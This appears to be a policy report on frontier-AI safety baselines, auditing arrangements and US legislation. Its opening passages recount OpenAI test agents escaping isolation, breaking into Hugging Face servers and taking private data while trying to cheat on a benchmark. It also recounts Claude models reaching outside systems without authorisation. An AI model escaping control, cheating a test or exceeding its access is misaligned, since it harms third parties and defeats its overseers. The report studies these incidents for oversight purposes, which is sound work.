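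The agents took over Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data while trying to cheat on a very hard test. No person told them to do this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents recognised that the break-in was wrong and refused to take part, while others had doubts but went ahead. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

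In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Several safeguards were missing or failed, and a baseline would have helped more with some than with others.

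| Safeguard | State in July 2026 | Would a baseline for the tier have required more? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | In place and tested, but the models got through flaws that nobody had known about | Probably not, beyond a second barrier behind the first |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Used on many training runs, but not on these tests | Yes, if it covered testing as well as release |
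| Protections that customers' versions have | Not applied to these tests | Partly, since testers must remove some of them to measure a model's full ability |
| Passing on early warnings | One team saw the signs, but the right leaders did not understand them | Yes, if it set a deadline and named who must respond |

In the four large breaches, no attacker clearly overcame a control that was working properly. Here, OpenAI's own models overcame their isolation. This is an imperfect example, because somebody had seen the isolation fail weeks earlier, but a baseline requirement for "tested isolation" would have been met in June and not in July.

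Monitoring is a simpler question of which systems the rules cover. At Target, the rules required a second login factor for payment networks but not for the billing system. Similarly, OpenAI's published tiers required little for an unreleased model taking a test, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Even the federal moderate baseline requires staff to report suspected incidents within a period that the agency sets. A similar rule would have required staff to report the observation in May to a specified recipient by a deadline.

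OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It also found that ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Both figures are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them with hindsight, and it had tuned the monitors used in its investigation to detect this kind of behaviour. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents are running and one that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

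OpenAI has since turned some of these lessons into rules. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These rules closely resemble baseline entries because each has a duty and a threshold or time limit that an assessor could check.

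Anthropic had similar trouble because of a more ordinary fault, a configuration error. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models were in fact connected to the internet. The isolation had never been in place, so regular checks by an assessor might well have caught the error.

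Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, after discovering more relevant transcripts while collecting material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. METR's involvement therefore helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to organize its records.

### What Washington has asked for

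Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September. The accord had no dates at the time, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
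| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an outside auditor; announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, before any audit had begun. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards they might be expected to check.

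The minimum standards are the closest the accord comes to a baseline, but each company sets its own, so there could be six different minimums. Even a short common minimum would be more useful to outsiders, because they could use it to compare the companies.

In October three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published more detailed advice, also voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules. It also covers near misses, a term that would have fit some of the warnings at OpenAI.

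The agencies list ten practices, from preparation to public reporting. Companies should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. Companies should also be able to stop an agent quickly, practise doing so, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. The advice is sensible, and much of it addresses what went wrong in July.

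It still falls well short of a tiered baseline. The ten practices don't get stricter as models become more dangerous. Two of the most important measures, the approved list and the limits on communication, apply only "where possible", so an assessor could not fail a company that had found them impossible. The agencies refer to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes outcomes, rather than to the controls in SP 800-53. They leave an incident severity scale to future work.

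The government already sorts models into two groups for one purpose. Under Executive Order 14409, from June, a model whose hacking ability meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government may then ask a participating developer for access up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to its first trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most tiers, because publishing a threshold for hacking ability might help attackers, but it also makes errors harder to find.

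NIST might write the public tiers, but it may not be independent enough to do so well. Its AI center belongs to the Commerce Department, yet officials there have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a tier determines whether a valuable model can go on sale, companies will lobby over where the line falls, and a standards body with weak independence would be poorly placed to settle the dispute.

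### California's alternative

California relies instead on disclosure. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) assessed the law for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

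The best argument against writing a detailed baseline now is that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective practices. But waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence in the meantime. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want more to follow. They think California needs stronger evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. They also note that the state has yet to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

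California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so the law may discourage companies from making promises specific enough to verify. If the state required every framework to contain numbered safeguards and measurable limits, each framework would become a checkable baseline, and California would not have to write the controls itself.

The assessment also illustrates how few independent specialists there are. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. They did the work in their previous jobs, so the moves do not discredit it, but any government hiring assessors will be competing with AI companies for the same people.

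### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would move some of these decisions to the federal government. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Trahan has revised an earlier FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations.

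| Bill | Who sets standards | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government, with standards that models must meet | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, which sets up the evaluations | Independent verification organisations | The government, because every advanced model needs approval before release |
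| FRONTIER Act | The new regulator sets up evaluations, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if it judges a model dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act is the most promising foundation for a baseline because it combines common standards with testers the companies do not choose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block a model without first setting the requirements it had to meet. This leaves room for judgment about new dangers, but it gives companies less guidance on what to build and testers less to check.

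SAFE would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face. Even SAFE's tests might have come too late, because the break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the model. The government would need standards for how companies run dangerous tests, and evaluators already on site would be well placed to check that companies follow them.

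The draft goes further than the other bills in regulating the speed of development. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much it puts into developing them, and could require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a power is the legal equivalent of marking a tier "do not proceed" when no adequate safeguards are known for it.

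The draft's biggest weakness is its delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency combined would improve 27-fold in that time (9¹·⁵). The regulator would be writing standards for models that do not exist when Congress votes. Duties with blanks to fill in would probably withstand these changes better than detailed specifications, as AC-2 has.

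None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so California could keep SB 53 or tighten it.

### A proposal for federal hazard levels

The closest proposal to a federal template is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared unsigned in November 2026. It calls on NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and "loss of control". The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check that each model's safeguards match its level.

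The proposal cites biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories as its models. It says each nuclear category has its own required safeguards, which is only partly right, because a facility's category mainly determines how much safety analysis its operator must do. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a fixed minimum set of safeguards plus a safety case better than it supports a complete list of safeguards for every level.

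The distinction matters for "loss of control". The agencies could plausibly write good requirements for protecting weights in six months, since much of the work already exists. They could also set rules for monitoring and for stopping agents, starting from the October practices. For a model that might sabotage its own developers, the top level should instead require a convincing safety case before the company goes ahead.

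Testing the levels against real incidents is a good idea. For the Hugging Face incident, the agencies could work out which level the research model would have been in beforehand, then check whether the safeguards for that level would have prevented the break-in or caught it in May. The draft would need more work if the model would have been in a low level, or if a company could have met the list's requirements without monitoring its tests.

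### Who appoints and pays the auditors

The federal proposals have not been adopted, and the outsiders now examining AI companies work on terms the companies have agreed to. At Anthropic, those terms changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

In the older kind of arrangement, an evaluator gets brief access to a model before release. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR was unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

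That month Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. Accenture's staff will attack new models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly, although the company acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if it offends Anthropic.

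In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools much as its own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can redact material in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic decides what material belongs in those categories.

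| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, by agreement | Nobody | Ten business days, plus company data | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | Six people, with access like that of its own risk teams | METR publishes, subject to redactions |
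| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Embedded staff, with no common standard for what they may see | No common standard for what they must report |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Not in the published commitments | Not in the published commitments |
| Federally funded research centers, as proposed for the executive order | Defense Department | Federal government | Models' hacking ability, for a classified assessment | Agencies make the final decision |
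| Examiners under the hazard-level proposal | Federal government | Presumably the federal government | Full access to models and facilities | Hazard levels are public; the proposal sets no rule for findings |

In every arrangement already under way, the company chooses who checks it. The Gujarat trial removed this weakness by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pool. The same weakness helps explain the doubts about Delve's reports and FedRAMP's assessors. Using the research centers would be a practical way to avoid it. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which matters because few assessors could safely handle a frontier model.

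METR's position is more complicated because independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and wholly dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Financial auditors would face much stricter rules about such ties.

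METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's evidence repeatedly and in public, which an evaluator anxious to please would avoid. Its ties matter most when its conclusions rest on evidence that Anthropic has redacted, because readers then have to take METR's word. They matter much less when readers can check its reasoning, as with the miscounted survey answer. Gyges's point about size is harder to answer. Examining a single kind of risk in DeepMind's model took six people working one day a week for three months, and METR's six people have a whole company to examine.

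Adding more embedded evaluators would not by itself make their results comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Solaiman also pointed out that testing a model without the software around it can miss much of what an agent can do. METR has shown that one method can cover several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and reported no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text. A shared baseline would make comparisons easier because every assessor would start from the same list of questions.

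Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It compares these evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. At present, an AI company's evaluators can only publish their findings, within limits the company has set. If they conclude that a safeguard is missing, the company still decides whether to release the model.
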